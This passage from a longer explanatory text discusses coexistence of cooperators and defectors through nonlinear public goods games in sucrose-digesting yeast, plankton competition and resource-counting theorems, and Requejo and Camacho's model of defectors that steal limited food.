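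√(k + (1 − k)x) − √((1 − k)x) − c.

Among non-producers, where x is close to zero, keeping 1 percent of the sugar gives a producer √0.01 = 0.1, a tenth of the growth it would have in a culture full of producers. In that full culture, the same 1 percent raises growth only from 0.995 to 1. The private share is thus worth 0.1 to a rare producer and 0.005 to a common one. Any cost between these two numbers lets both types invade, and the mixture settles where the advantage is zero:

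x* = [(k − c²)/(2c)]²/(1 − k).

| Private share k | Cost c | Advantage of a rare producer | Advantage of a rare non-producer | Game with the same signs | Producers in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.004 | 0.096 | −0.001 | Harmony game | 100% |
| 1% | 0.02 | 0.080 | 0.015 | Snowdrift game | 5.8% |
| 1% | 0.12 | −0.020 | 0.115 | Prisoner's dilemma | 0% |
| 2% | 0.02 | 0.121 | 0.010 | Snowdrift game | 24.5% |
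| 5% | 0.02 | 0.204 | −0.005 | Harmony game | 100% |

The same yeast can therefore be in any of the three games. Economists and biologists call such a model a nonlinear public goods game, because everyone shares the product and its value is not proportional to its quantity. The outcome also depends on which way the curve bends. If growth rose with the square of sugar, the private 1 percent would be worth 0.0001 to a rare producer and 0.02 to a common one. If production reduced growth by an amount between those two values, neither type could invade the other, and the game would be a stag hunt.

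The model also explains why producers declined when Gore's team added glucose. At k = 0.01 and c = 0.02, the two types do equally well when the common pool is at about 6 percent of its maximum. If added glucose supplies part of that amount, producers decline until the pool returns to the same level. If added glucose alone is enough to reach that level, producers disappear.

In *Genome-driven evolutionary game theory helps understand the rise of metabolic interdependencies*, Zomorrodi and Segrè (2017) found the same three games without choosing a curve in advance. They used a model of yeast's whole metabolism, built from its genome, to calculate how fast producers and non-producers would grow when grown together. The game was a prisoner's dilemma when production costs were high or producers kept little of the sugar, a harmony game when costs were low and producers kept much of it, and a snowdrift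 game in between. Adding glucose to the simulated medium turned the whole snowdrift region into a prisoner's dilemma.

### Mixtures that outgrow pure producers

In the drivers' game, a second shoveller doesn't change the pair's total, but extra yeast producers can lower the group's total. In *A Mixture of “Cheats” and “Co-Operators” Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit*, MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues (2010) put producers and non-producers on plates of sucrose jelly and counted the cells after the sugar had run out. Mixtures of the two strains produced more cells than either strain alone.

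The researchers had first checked that making invertase lowers a cell's fitness but helps a group grow, which makes the non-producers cheats. They grew both strains on scarce glucose, which causes producers to make invertase even though there is no sucrose to digest, and the non-producers were 4 percent fitter. On sucrose, a culture of only producers grew at 0.56 doublings an hour, and a culture of only non-producers grew at 0.46.

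A group can have too many producers partly because yeast trade growth speed against yield, the same trade-off that separates fermenting from respiring yeast. Cells surrounded by glucose convert it into growth inefficiently, and a few non-producers keep the glucose level down, which reduces this waste. Producers also adjust their invertase output to the glucose around them rather than to the remaining sucrose, so they can spend resources making more enzyme than they need to digest it.

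The payoff table can represent this. The average payoff in a well-mixed population is

Rx² + (S + T)x(1 − x) + P(1 − x)²,

and in a snowdrift game it peaks at a mixture if S + T is greater than 2R. When drivers split a fixed cost, the two sides are exactly equal, which puts the best outcome at x = 1. A slight waste by pairs of cooperators is enough to move it.

Selection need not lead to the mixture that grows best. Gore made this point in The Scientist's *Cheating yeast help group*, explaining that if the strains grow at different rates, their shares keep changing, so one has to ask where they will end up. MacLean's team estimated this endpoint from the strains' relative fitness at different starting shares. The strains were equally fit at about 38 percent producers on well-mixed plates and 46 percent on poorly mixed ones. A model based on the yeast's biochemistry had predicted 31 to 39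 percent and 42 to 55 percent, respectively. It also predicted that yeast at this balance would outgrow pure producers, but that a different mixture would grow better still.

Poor mixing helped producers here because more of their glucose went to other producers. In the usual snowdrift simulations on a grid, poor mixing has the opposite effect. In those on EvoLudo, an online collection, cooperators generally become rarer when individuals play only with their neighbours, because each does best by differing from those around it. The four payoffs therefore predict the coexistence of these yeasts better than they predict the effect of poor mixing.

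### Crowded and sparse cultures

The replicator equation includes the share of producers but not the number of cells. For yeast on sucrose the number matters, because a few cells in a large volume of liquid lose nearly all their glucose to the medium. Sanchez and Gore (2013), in *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics*, tracked both quantities. They started 60 mixed cultures at different cell densities and shares of producers, let them grow, and diluted each 667-fold into fresh medium every day for five days.

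Cultures with enough cells settled into a stable mixture. When producers were scarce, little glucose reached the common pool and the population shrank. In the thinner culture, producers gained on non-producers because of the sugar they kept, and as they multiplied, the pool refilled and the population recovered. Non-producers then grew faster because they spent no resources on making invertase, and the producers' share fell again. The swings became smaller until producers made up 8.6 percent of the cells.

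Cultures that started with too few cells died out, even though the producers' share rose as the cultures declined. The producers outgrew their rivals but could not replace their own losses. These yeasts therefore have both a stable mixture and a threshold, like the cross-feeding *E. coli* in the earlier model.

The stable mixture of producers and non-producers held 57,800 cells per microlitre, only 3 percent fewer than a culture of pure producers. But it contained only about 5,000 producers per microlitre, compared with nearly 60,000 in the pure culture, and this made it fragile. When Sanchez and Gore diluted six cultures of each kind 32,000-fold on a single day, all the pure cultures recovered and all the mixed ones died. Permanently raising the daily dilution from 667-fold to 1,739-fold in one step killed five of six mixed cultures, but all six survived when the researchers first held it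 at 1,333-fold for ten days.

Low population density also works against free-riders in another yeast, *Kluyveromyces lactis*. In *Population density constrains coexistence of cooperative and cheating Kluyveromyces lactis*, Zorrilla González and Travisano (2026) grew two strains together and, at each daily transfer, kept only the cells that sank within seven minutes. One strain forms clusters that sink quickly, while the other grows faster as single cells but sinks well only when it sticks to a cluster. In less dense cultures, the single cells met fewer clusters and declined faster. The evidence for lasting coexistence is weaker than in the sucrose experiments, because the predicted final shares were extrapolated from curves fitted to 15 daily transfers.

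### Keeping more of the sugar

The private share can evolve. Raj and Saini (2024), in *Increased privatization of a public resource leads to spread of cooperation*, grew six cultures on sucrose for 200 generations, each starting with equal numbers of producers and non-producers. Producers fell to 30 percent after the first day, but by the end they made up about 70 percent in all six cultures.

Only the producers had changed. Evolved producers still made up about half the culture after one day of competition with the original non-producers, whereas evolved non-producers did no better against the original producers than their ancestors had. All six producer lines had gained extra copies of DNA segments containing genes for sugar transporters, the proteins that carry glucose and fructose into the cell, and three of the lines had also duplicated SUC2.

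Raj and Saini conclude that the producers had evolved to take up more of the sugar they split. This is the most likely explanation, given how similar the changes were in separate lines, but they inferred it from the genes and did not measure how much sugar each cell kept. The producers apparently did not need to compete with non-producers to improve, since producers that evolved alone on sucrose for 200 generations improved about as much against the original non-producers.

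In Raj and Saini's model, a larger private share raises the proportion of producers that coexist with non-producers. The square-root example shows the same effect, and also that a large enough private share could eliminate non-producers. At a cost of 0.02, doubling the private share from 1 to 2 percent raises producers from 5.8 to 24.5 percent of the population. At 5 percent, non-producers disappear because producers keep enough to do better whatever the mix of the population. The 70 percent in the experiment may therefore be a stage on the way to exclusion rather than a stable balance.

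### One sugar or two?

Two yeast strains that differ in little more than one gene both persist in one flask on one sugar. This appears to break the competitive exclusion principle, because nothing about the strains' food or territory would lead an ecologist to expect them to have different niches.

A defender of the principle could count an advantage when rare as a difference in niche, much as Nicholson required each species to have some advantage over the others. But if that is all a difference in niche means, the principle is circular, because it reduces to the claim that types coexist stably when each can recover after becoming rare.

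Counting resources gives a better defence. An experimenter supplies only sucrose, but the producers turn it into a second food, free glucose. A producer feeds on sucrose through the sugar it keeps, while a non-producer depends mostly on the common pool. In MacLean's strains, non-producers can also take up some sucrose directly, though slowly, so the two diets overlap but are not the same. Two consumers on two resources are within the limit that Tao and colleagues state.

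This defence can be tested, because it predicts that coexistence should end without the difference between the two foods. The experiments support this prediction. In Gore's cultures, adding enough glucose eliminated the producers. On glucose alone, MacLean's non-producers had a 4 percent advantage and nothing to offset it. In Raj and Saini's cultures on simple sugars, neither strain seemed to be at a disadvantage, and their shares mostly drifted without direction, as expected when strains are equally fit.

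A second resource makes coexistence possible but does not guarantee it. If growth were proportional to sugar, one strain would exclude the other even though producers would still have their private supply of glucose. So the yeast experiments refute the everyday version of the principle, in which eating the same sugar is enough for exclusion, but are consistent with the version in which coexisting consumers cannot outnumber resources.

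### How long a mixture lasts

In a finite population without mutation or immigration, chance eventually removes one type from any mixture, even a stable one. Cremer, Reichenbach and Frey (2009), in *The edge of neutral evolution in social dilemmas*, calculated how long this takes in different games.

They used a Moran process, which keeps the population at N individuals. At each step one individual reproduces, with a probability proportional to its fitness, and a randomly chosen one dies. N steps make a generation. If selection is weak, the outcome depends on the payoffs only through g_C and g_D. The table, calculated from their equations, gives the average number of generations until one type is gone, starting from equal numbers. In the prisoner's dilemma, defectors always lead by 0.1. In the snowdrift game, g_C and g_D are both 0.1.

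| Population size | Prisoner's dilemma | Neutral case | Snowdrift game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 32 | 69 | 180 |
| 500 | 45 | 347 | 1.5 million |
| 1,000 | 52 | 693 | 270 billion |

In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperators shrink by a roughly constant percentage per generation, so a population ten times as large takes only a little longer to lose them, and the time grows like the logarithm of N. In the neutral case the average time is N ln 2, so it grows in proportion to N. In the snowdrift game, chance has to push the population all the way to the edge while selection pulls it back. If both advantages equal g, the equations give approximately

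2√π · N · e^(Ng/4)/(Ng)^(3/2)

generations for large N, and the exponential soon overwhelms everything else.

Antal and Scheuring, in *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations*, studied populations that begin with a single mutant. In any given game, a lone cooperator that takes over needs the same time on average as a lone defector that takes over, even if one takeover is far less likely than the other. A takeover in a large stag hunt is therefore extremely rare, but quick when it happens. They also found that when one of the two advantages is close to zero, so that the stable mixture is almost entirely one type, the exponential delay appears only in larger populations.

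Chance also weakens Hardin's claim that the slower species always loses, however small the gap. In the prisoner's dilemma of Cremer and colleagues, cooperators who start at one half and always trail by c take over with probability

1/(1 + e^(cN/2)).

If cooperators' fitness is 0.001 lower than defectors' in a population of 1,000, cooperators win 38 percent of the time. One type still excludes the other, but the survivor is often the slower-growing one. Cremer and colleagues put the boundary between practically neutral evolution and evolution determined by selection at cN = 2.5. In a population of a million, the same fitness difference leaves cooperators no realistic chance of winning.

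Yeast cultures are easily large enough for a snowdrift mixture to outlast any experiment. Sanchez and Gore's mixed cultures were smallest just after the daily dilution, when they held about 87 cells per microlitre, 7 of them producers. Even a 50-microlitre drop would restart with more than 300 producers.

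## Plankton: more species than resources

Two yeast strains can coexist on one sugar without violating the exclusion principle because the producers turn sucrose into a second food. The coexistence of phytoplankton, the drifting algae of lakes and seas, is harder to explain. Tens of species can share a small volume of water, though nearly all of them live on light and much the same dissolved minerals. In *The Paradox of the Plankton*, the ecologist G. E. Hutchinson (1961) asked why one species had not replaced the rest.

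### Exclusion against the seasons

Hutchinson had good reason to expect strong competition among plankton, because experiments with added nutrients had shown that natural waters are very short of nutrients in summer. Light fades with depth, so each species might have had its own layer, but turbulence keeps moving the cells up and down.

Hutchinson's main explanation was that conditions change before exclusion finishes. He compared the time one species needs to replace another under constant conditions with the time the environment takes to change significantly. Among laboratory animals in controlled conditions, one species replaces the other before the environment changes. Birds and mammals live for several years, so the winning species has to cope with every season. Algae fall in between because they reproduce in days or weeks, and the season changes at about the time when one species would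 have won. Hutchinson noticed that the principle's supporters were mostly laboratory workers and people who studied vertebrates, while its main critics studied insects in the field.

Changing seasons alone are not enough to maintain coexistence, however. Suppose that alga A grows 1 percent a day faster than alga B for half the year and 0.9 percent a day slower for the other half. The ratio of A to B still rises by a fifth each year, and A has a thousandfold lead after about 38 years. As in Hardin's bank example, but with alternating interest rates, the species with the higher average growth rate displaces the other.

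Both species can last only if the changes favour whichever one is rare. Armstrong and McGehee (1976), in *Coexistence of Species Competing for Shared Resources*, constructed such a case, in which each species has its own growing season and dies back quickly outside it. A rare species has nearly all the nutrient available when its season starts, so it grows fast, whereas a common species soon uses up the nutrient and slows its own growth. Any number of species can live on one nutrient in this way.

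Hutchinson himself worried that chance should eliminate species from a community that never reaches equilibrium. Yet the same few diatoms, algae with glassy shells, occur together through centuries or even millennia of sediment in Linsley Pond, Connecticut. He thought it unreasonable to explain such a regular record by supposing that each species repeatedly died out and returned from elsewhere.

He also considered ways in which algae could coexist without constant change. Some species need vitamins that others produce, and a predator may hold back a species that would otherwise outcompete the rest. In lakes, many planktonic algae may be bottom-dwellers that have their own niches there and drift into open water for part of the year. He doubted that vitamins and predators could explain the coexistence of tens of species, and for the open ocean he saw no explanation other than a community that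 never reaches equilibrium.

He still accepted the principle. He called it "analytically true", meaning that it follows from its assumptions, and used the plankton to find out which assumption fails.

### Two species and one resource

Let R be the amount of a resource that is available. Each species' per-capita growth rate rises with R, and each species has a break-even level, R1* for species 1 and R2* for species 2, at which its births balance its deaths.

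At a steady state, a surviving species neither grows nor shrinks, so R must equal R1* if species 1 survives and R2* if species 2 survives. A well-mixed pool has only one value of R, so both species can survive only if R1* and R2* are exactly equal. Even then, their coexistence is not stable. In *Some Mathematical Problems Concerning the Ecological Principle of Competitive Exclusion*, McGehee and Armstrong (1977) describe such a tie as producing a line of possible mixtures. The populations do not tend to return to any particular mixture, so they drift as in the neutral case of a game.

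If the levels differ, the species with the lower level wins. This is Tilman's R* rule. Suppose that R1* is lower and that the resource is a mineral nutrient, which is either free or bound in living cells. The argument follows a theorem in *Competitive Exclusion* (Armstrong and McGehee, 1980) and has three steps.

1. While R is below R1*, both species shrink. Their deaths release nutrient, so R rises.
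2. Once R has reached R1*, it cannot fall below that level again, because at R1* species 1 holds steady while species 2 is still shrinking and releasing nutrient.
3. From then on species 1 never declines. It cannot grow forever either, so R settles at R1*, where species 2 cannot replace its losses and dies out.

(Species 2 also starves if R approaches R1* from below without reaching it.) Gause's tubes followed this pattern, with *P. aurelia* as species 1.

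The counting is similar with more resources. Each surviving species adds one break-even condition, and each resource adds one level that can adjust to meet those conditions. Two algae can coexist on nitrogen and phosphorus if each can survive on less of one nutrient than its rival can, but a third alga would add a condition that the two nutrient levels could meet only by coincidence. Robert MacArthur and Richard Levins called such a coincidence "infinitely unlikely" in 1964. McGehee and Armstrong proved that no steady state with more species than resources is stable, because an arbitrarily small change in the growth rates can abolish it, whereas a stable steady state survives small changes.

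The theorem assumes a steady state and perfect mixing. It also assumes that growth depends only on the resources, so species affect one another only through what they consume, and that every portion of a resource is equally good. Only resources in short supply count, because adding more of a plentiful one does not affect growth.

### Coexistence through cycles

Volterra's original proof seemed to do without the steady state. He assumed that growth is linear in the resource, which makes the per-capita growth rate of species 1 equal to γ1(R − R1*) and that of species 2 equal to γ2(R − R2*), where γ1 and γ2 are constants. Dividing each rate by its constant and subtracting gives

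(1/γ1) d(ln N1)/dt − (1/γ2) d(ln N2)/dt = R2* − R1*.

R has dropped out, so species 1 gains on species 2 at a constant rate by this measure, however much the resource fluctuates. Since N1 cannot grow without limit, N2 must fall to zero. Later authors extended the result to several resources, still with linear growth.

Armstrong and McGehee objected that no real species grows like this, because each has a maximum growth rate however much food there is. Once growth levels off, R no longer cancels. Armstrong and McGehee (1976) acknowledge in *Coexistence of Two Competitors on One Resource* that A. L. Koch had already simulated two predators lasting indefinitely on one prey in 1974. They went on to prove that this can happen.

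In their worked example, a "saturating" predator can eat only so much, while a "linear" predator eats in proportion to the prey available. With R prey, their per-capita growth rates are

saturating: 0.15R/(R + 50) − 0.1

linear: 0.00099R − 0.11.

| Prey | Saturating predator | Linear predator |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | −0.025 | −0.061 |
| 100 | 0 | −0.011 |
| 111 | 0.003 | 0 |
| 150 | 0.013 | 0.039 |
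| 250 | 0.025 | 0.138 |

The saturating predator breaks even at 100 prey and the linear predator at about 111, so the saturating predator would win if the populations stayed constant. But when it lives alone with the prey, the populations fluctuate. The predators multiply until they have eaten most of the prey, then starve, and the prey recover.

Such swings harm the saturating predator, because it cannot eat enough in good times to make up for the bad ones. Suppose, for simplicity, that the prey spend half the time at 50 and half at 250. The saturating predator then loses 0.025 at the low level and gains 0.025 at the high one, so its population stays the same overall. The linear predator is affected only by the average, which is 150 prey. This is well above what it needs, so it can invade. When the linear predator lives alone with the prey, the prey settle at 111, which is enough for a few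 saturating predators to multiply. Each predator therefore increases when it is rare. In a computer simulation, Armstrong and McGehee added a few linear predators to the cycle of the saturating predator and its prey, and all three populations settled into a lasting cycle.

An advantage when rare does not always guarantee persistence. Armstrong and McGehee cite a model of three competitors in which a rare species always recovers, but each round of swings brings the populations closer to zero. McGehee and Armstrong ruled this out for two predators on one prey by proving that there is a ring-shaped region of population sizes, away from zero for all three species, that the populations never leave once they enter it. J. Zicarelli then extended the result to any number of predators on one prey.

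Cycles of this kind cannot solve the plankton puzzle for algae that compete for a single mineral nutrient, because the three-step argument above leads to a steady state without assuming linear growth. Such cycles can solve it in theory when there are four nutrients. In Armstrong and McGehee's model, three species cycle on three nutrients, and the timing of the cycle gives any number of further species separate growing seasons on the fourth. Armstrong and McGehee chose the equations for ease of proof and did not present them as realistic biology.

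How often predators coexist through cycles in nature is uncertain. In *The Impact of Consumer–Resource Cycles on the Coexistence of Competing Consumers*, Abrams and Holt (2002) calculated how far the linear predator's break-even level can vary before one predator excludes the other. If the saturating predator reaches half its maximum feeding rate when prey are at a tenth of their carrying capacity, the range can be as wide as 43 percent of that capacity. If it reaches that rate only when prey are at four fifths of capacity, the range in their examples is at most about half a percent. The mechanism is therefore more than a mathematical curiosity, but Abrams and Holt knew of no empirical demonstration from the previous two decades.

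Armstrong and McGehee concluded that the exclusion principle should cover only coexistence at fixed population sizes. Another response is to widen the meaning of "resource". *More competitors than resources*, a set of lecture notes, treats variation in the food supply as something like a second resource, since a saturating predator does better when the supply varies less. A predator that eats the competitors can also count as a resource. Under this wider definition, species no longer outnumber resources, but it risks the circularity that Gilbert, Reynoldson and Hobart complained about.

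### Which assumption gives way

The recent proof in *On non-monotonic steady state response curves* still assumes a steady state but not linear growth. It uses the Jacobian matrix, a table of how a small change in each population or resource affects the rate of change of all the others. If the populations return exponentially to the steady state after a small disturbance, the determinant of this matrix is not zero. The determinant can be nonzero only if the consumers and resources all fit into separate closed loops of influence. A consumer at a steady state has no direct effect on its own per-capita growth, so its loop must pass through a resource that it eats. The loops therefore pair every consumer with a different resource from its diet. By Hall's marriage theorem, such a pairing exists exactly when every group of r consumers eats at least r resources between them.

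The proof also covers cross-feeding. A waste product that serves as food, like the acetate of the *E. coli* strains, counts as a resource. But if the list of resources stays the same, more cross-feeding cannot support more species, because the pairing depends only on which species consume which resources.

Cross-feeding communities can exceed the limit when they are away from a steady state. Shimada and Kaneko (2026), in *Cross-feeding yields high-dimensional chaos and coexistence of species beyond exclusion principle*, simulated 300 species that exchanged 30 chemicals. When the populations settled down or cycled regularly, at most about 30 species remained. When they fluctuated chaotically in many dimensions, far more species were present at any moment, but usually none was present throughout. The simulation kept every population above a tiny minimum, to represent migration or mutation,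 so no species could die out. These communities stay diverse because species from a permanent reserve keep replacing one another, which is close to the explanation that Hutchinson found unconvincing for Linsley Pond.

*Global Continuation of Stable Periodic Orbits in Systems of Competing Predators* (Church, Dai and colleagues, 2025) also drops the assumption of a steady state, but its model needs no such reserve. The model keeps perfect mixing, constant conditions and predator growth that depends only on the prey. Each predator's feeding rate levels off as prey become abundant, and one predator breaks even at 40 prey, the other at 41. Using computer calculations with strict bounds on rounding error, the paper proves that stable cycles containing both predators exist when the prey's carrying capacity is between about 93 and 126, which settled a problem from 1981. The predator that needs 41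 prey disappears at the lower end of this range, but the one that needs only 40 disappears at the upper end, so the R* rule can predict the wrong loser when populations cycle. The predator that needs 40 saturates much earlier, so large swings harm it more.

Two other models keep the steady state. In *Competitive exclusion and coexistence in a model with age-structured resource*, Girel and Richard (2026) drop the assumption that the resource is uniform and let two competitors prefer prey of different ages. The competitors can coexist stably if one eats mainly young prey and the other mainly old, much as if the ages were separate resources, but not if one takes twice as much as the other at every age. Differences in age among the competitors themselves do not have this effect.

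Tao and colleagues drop the assumption that growth depends only on resources. One of their predators finds prey faster by watching the other, as some seabirds do. Suppose the watcher needs 120 prey to persist when hunting without help, but only 100 when there are many informants to watch, while the informant always needs 110. A watcher population on its own reduces the prey to 120, which is still enough for the informant to invade. The watcher can also invade an informant population, which leaves 110 prey, because it then needs only 100. The model reproduced the numbers of two seabirds, kittiwakes and murres, that nest on the same cliffs, as well as laboratory records of coexisting flour beetles and fruit flies. The fit shows that the mechanism could be at work, but for the insects Tao and colleagues only suggest which signals might carry the information.

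### What a two-type game leaves out

A two-type game with constant payoffs has no variable for the food supply. Only x, the share of cooperators, changes, and the replicator equation gives x a single direction at each value. Cooperators and defectors therefore cannot coexist through cycles, whatever the payoffs, because x would have to rise through some value and later fall through the same value. Seasonal changes cannot sustain coexistence either, because the payoffs are constant.

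The saturating predator grows faster than the linear one when there are fewer than about 116 prey, and more slowly when there are more, whatever their shares. No choice of R, S, T and P can reproduce this switch, because under a payoff table, which type grows faster depends only on the shares.

The remaining case is snowdrift coexistence, in which each type's success depends directly on the mix of types. The watcher and the informant resemble this case, since each has the advantage when rare. Snowdrift coexistence does not contradict the resource theorem. McGehee and Armstrong proved that two species cannot coexist stably if both growth rates depend on a single shared factor set by the species' current numbers. In a snowdrift game with a fixed population size, growth depends on two factors, the mix of types and the crowding that keeps the total constant.

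The prediction that cooperators will vanish in a prisoner's dilemma assumes that the payoffs stay the same as cooperators become rarer. In a pond or a flask, the food supply may change along with the shares of cooperators and defectors. A model then needs at least one more variable, such as the cell density that Sanchez and Gore tracked in their yeast.

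## Defectors that steal limited resources: a claimed exception

The profit from stealing depends on how much the victims own. *Coexistence of Cooperators and Defectors in Well Mixed Populations* (Requejo and Camacho, 2012) uses this fact to bring the food supply into a prisoner's dilemma. Each individual in the model carries a store of food that others can steal from, and cooperators and defectors settle into a stable mixture for a wide range of costs and gains. In a later review, Requejo, writing as Requejo-Martínez, presented the result as the first exception he knew of to the competitive exclusion principle.

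### Stores worth robbing

The environment supplies food at a constant total rate and gives both types the same amount on average. An individual whose stored food exceeds a limit E_s splits into two copies, each with half the food. Individuals meet at random, and both types die with the same probability f per encounter.

Cooperators do nothing when they meet another individual. They count as cooperators only because they are better to meet than defectors, who steal. A defector spends E_c of its own resources to take up to E_r from its partner, or everything the partner has if that is less than E_r. A defector with less than E_c does not attack. Requejo-Martínez calls the cooperators free-riders and the defectors parasites.

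Suppose first that everyone has plenty of food, with E_r = 600 and E_c = 300. Two cooperators leave each other alone, so R = 0. A defector that robs a cooperator gains 600 and uses up 300, so T = 300 and S = −600. Two defectors take 600 from each other and each uses up 300, so P = −300. This is a prisoner's dilemma with equal gains from switching, because stealing yields a net 300 against either type of partner. Cooperators should therefore disappear, as in the donation game.

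### How scarcity changes the payoffs

The population doesn't stay rich, because individuals with plenty of food split, and their numbers grow until food is scarce. Many victims then own less than 600. Let A be the average amount that a defector takes from a cooperator, and let p be the fraction of defectors that can afford to attack. The average payoffs become

R = 0,  S = −pA,  T = p(A − E_c),  P = −pE_c.

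If A is held fixed, a rare cooperator has an advantage of g_C = p(E_c − A) and a rare defector has an advantage of g_D = p(A − E_c). The game is a prisoner's dilemma when the average theft A is greater than its cost E_c, and a harmony game when it is less. When the two are equal, both advantages are zero.

However, A is not fixed. If defectors become more common, they rob each cooperator more often and find less in its store. This slows the cooperators' reproduction but also makes stealing less profitable. If the defectors lose more than the cooperators do, the defectors' share falls again and the cooperators' stores recover.

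A food budget shows where this process can stop. Per encounter, each individual receives an amount e from the environment. A cooperator loses pA(1 − x) to theft on average, and death removes f times the average store. A defector gains pAx from cooperators, pays pE_c, and also loses f times the average store of its type. (Thefts between defectors only move food around within the group.) In a steady state both budgets balance, and subtracting one from the other gives

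p(A − E_c) = f(average store of defectors − average store of cooperators).

If deaths are rare, the right-hand side is close to zero, so A must be approximately equal to E_c. A defector then gains about as much from an average theft as it uses to carry it out.

To find the mixture at which this happens, Requejo and Camacho assumed that the average theft is proportional to the share of cooperators, A = kx. The replicator equation becomes

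dx/dt = p x(1 − x)(E_c − kx).

The share of cooperators rises when kx is below E_c and falls when kx is above E_c, so the mixture x = E_c/k is stable as long as k is larger than E_c. If k is smaller, defectors never do better than cooperators, and cooperators take over. The factor p may change over time, but it is always positive, so it affects only the speed of these changes.

The slope k is the average theft when nearly everyone cooperates. Defectors are then too rare to affect the cooperators' stores much, and Requejo and Camacho assumed that the stores are spread evenly between 0 and E_s. With E_s = 1000, 40 percent of cooperators own at least 600 and lose 600 when robbed. The other 60 percent lose everything they have, which is 300 on average. The overall average is 0.4 × 600 + 0.6 × 300 = 420. In general,

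k = E_r − E_r²/(2E_s), so x = E_c/(E_r − E_r²/(2E_s)).

In the example, x is 300/420, or about 0.71. If cooperators rise to 90 percent, the average theft brings in 378 and defectors profit by 78. If cooperators fall to 50 percent, the average theft brings in 210 and defectors lose 90.

The simplifying assumption A = kx is too favorable to cooperators. It implies that the average theft falls to zero as cooperators become rare, so they could always recover. In the model, even a lone cooperator among defectors keeps receiving food from the environment, so the average theft stays above zero. If it also stays above E_c, the cost of an attack, defectors take over. Coexistence therefore requires E_c to lie between the average theft when cooperators are rare and that when they are common.

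### Simulations of the full model

Requejo and Camacho's 2011 preprint of the paper contains further simulations that track every individual's store. In one, with E_c = 300, E_r = 700 and one death per hundred encounters, four very different starting populations all ended with about 5,380 cooperators and 4,580 defectors. Cooperators were therefore 54 percent of the population, not the 66 percent the formula predicts. At 54 percent, the straight line gives an average theft of 246, but the food budget requires nearly 300. Cooperators in the simulation therefore keep more food than the line predicts. Predictions improved greatly when Requejo and Camacho replaced the line with a curve fitted to the simulations.

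In this example, each individual receives about 42 units of food per encounter. Death removes fewer than 10 of them, since one individual in a hundred dies and no store exceeds 1,000. Attacks must use up the rest, so the defectors waste more than three quarters of the population's food by moving food from one store to another.

The formula fails for the paper's opening example, where E_c = 660 and E_r = 970. It gives k ≈ 500, which is less than the cost, so cooperators should take over. In the simulation, however, both types persisted. The formula assumes that deaths are rare, but in this example they were as frequent as encounters. Frequent deaths leave more food for each survivor, which probably explains why stealing was still advantageous. When Requejo and Camacho made deaths rarer, coexistence and takeovers by cooperators both became possible over a wider range of costs and gains.

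The total food supply has little effect on the proportions of cooperators and defectors. When Requejo and Camacho cut the supply to a fifth, the population also shrank to about a fifth. The proportion of cooperators rose slightly and briefly, then returned to its old value. Restoring the supply briefly helped defectors. "Scarcity" in this model therefore means little food per individual, and the population grows until food is scarce in this sense, however much arrives.

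Even a population averaging 93 individuals kept both types, with about 53 percent cooperators, although the shares fluctuated more. But when the food supply rose and fell slowly, one such population dropped to about 15 individuals long enough for defectors to take over by chance.

### Hunger, attacks and space

*Evolution of cooperation mediated by limiting resources* (2011), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, modelled individuals that use stored food to survive as well as to reproduce, and die when their store is empty. Scarcity could let cooperators take over the whole population. The two types did not coexist in simulations of this model. Requejo-Martínez reports that in the two main outcomes, either cooperators or defectors died out, depending on the cost of stealing and the profit from it.

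So coexistence depends on what individuals use the food for. *Analytical models for well-mixed populations of cooperators and defectors under limiting resources* (Requejo and Camacho, 2012) examines this difference using simpler versions of the model that can be solved with equations. Each individual has either one unit of food or none. A defector with a unit attacks others at random, takes the victim's unit if it has one, and loses its own with probability q, which serves as the cost.

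When starvation is fatal, defectors win if q is below 0.62, cooperators win if it is above 0.72, and both can persist in between. The simulations showed no such range of coexistence, and Requejo and Camacho suspect that the simpler model has one because it allows only two sizes of store.

When deaths are random, coexistence is much easier. It depends on q and on a, the number of attacks that a defector with food would make in an average lifetime. Their equations imply that a few cooperators can increase among defectors if

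(1 + qa)² > 1 + a + a√(1 + a).

| Attacks per lifetime, a | Lowest cost q at which cooperators survive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.18 |

More frequent attacks help the cooperators. Requejo and Camacho explain that defectors also attack one another, and a defector that has lost its food cannot attack anyone. If defectors attack often enough, few of them can steal at any moment.

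The simple version predicts that some defectors always survive when q is below 1, but in the full simulations cooperators could take over completely when costs were high. Requejo and Camacho reran the simulations with larger populations to see whether chance was responsible. In some cases it was, because only a few defectors remained and a random fluctuation removed them. But at large enough costs, defectors died out in the larger populations too.

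A third version, in Requejo and Camacho's *Scarcity may promote cooperation in populations of simple agents* (2013), keeps the population at a constant size, as a shortage of space might. The food supply then affects who survives, because the population cannot grow to use up extra food. With q = 0.5, cooperators persist only if a defector with food makes more than 7.58 attacks for each unit of food it receives from the environment. If it makes 10, doubling the food supply reduces this to 5, and the cooperators die out.

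Requejo and Camacho suggest testing this constant-size version in chemostats, in which microbes grow in a steady flow of medium. They also point out that cooperative strains of yeast and *E. coli* have survived in unstructured cultures with little glucose. Those experiments broadly agree with the model but don't test its mechanism. The yeast defectors in the sucrose experiments, for instance, take sugar that leaks from their neighbours without using any of their own resources to get it.

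### Does the model break the principle?

Requejo-Martínez argues that the competitive exclusion principle applies to cooperators and defectors in this model because individuals meet at random, inherit fixed rules of behaviour and never mutate into the other type, which makes the two types as separate as two species. He also recalls Hardin's view that facts cannot disprove the principle, since two species that seem to coexist may only be taking a long time to exclude each other. On that view, a counterexample has to come from theory, and the model provides a mixture of the two types that stays stable indefinitely.

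At the mixture, A equals E_c, so T equals R and S equals P. This makes the game neutral, meaning that an individual would do equally well with either strategy, whoever its partner was. In a snowdrift game at equilibrium, the two types have the same average payoff, but an individual still does better by playing the opposite of its partner's strategy. Requejo and Camacho therefore described their result as the first case of coexistence in a well-mixed population whose game is not a snowdrift game. An experimenter who could measure the payoffs of single encounters would notice the difference.

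Neutral payoffs don't explain why the mixture is stable, though. If the payoffs stayed neutral, a population that chance had moved to a new mixture would have no tendency to return. It returns because the payoffs change as soon as the shares do. Requejo and Camacho do not make the case against an exception, but their own equation supplies it once this change is included. The bracket can be rewritten as

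p(E_c − kx) = pE_c(1 − x) − p(k − E_c)x,

so their equation is the replicator equation for fixed payoffs with

g_C = pE_c and g_D = p(k − E_c).

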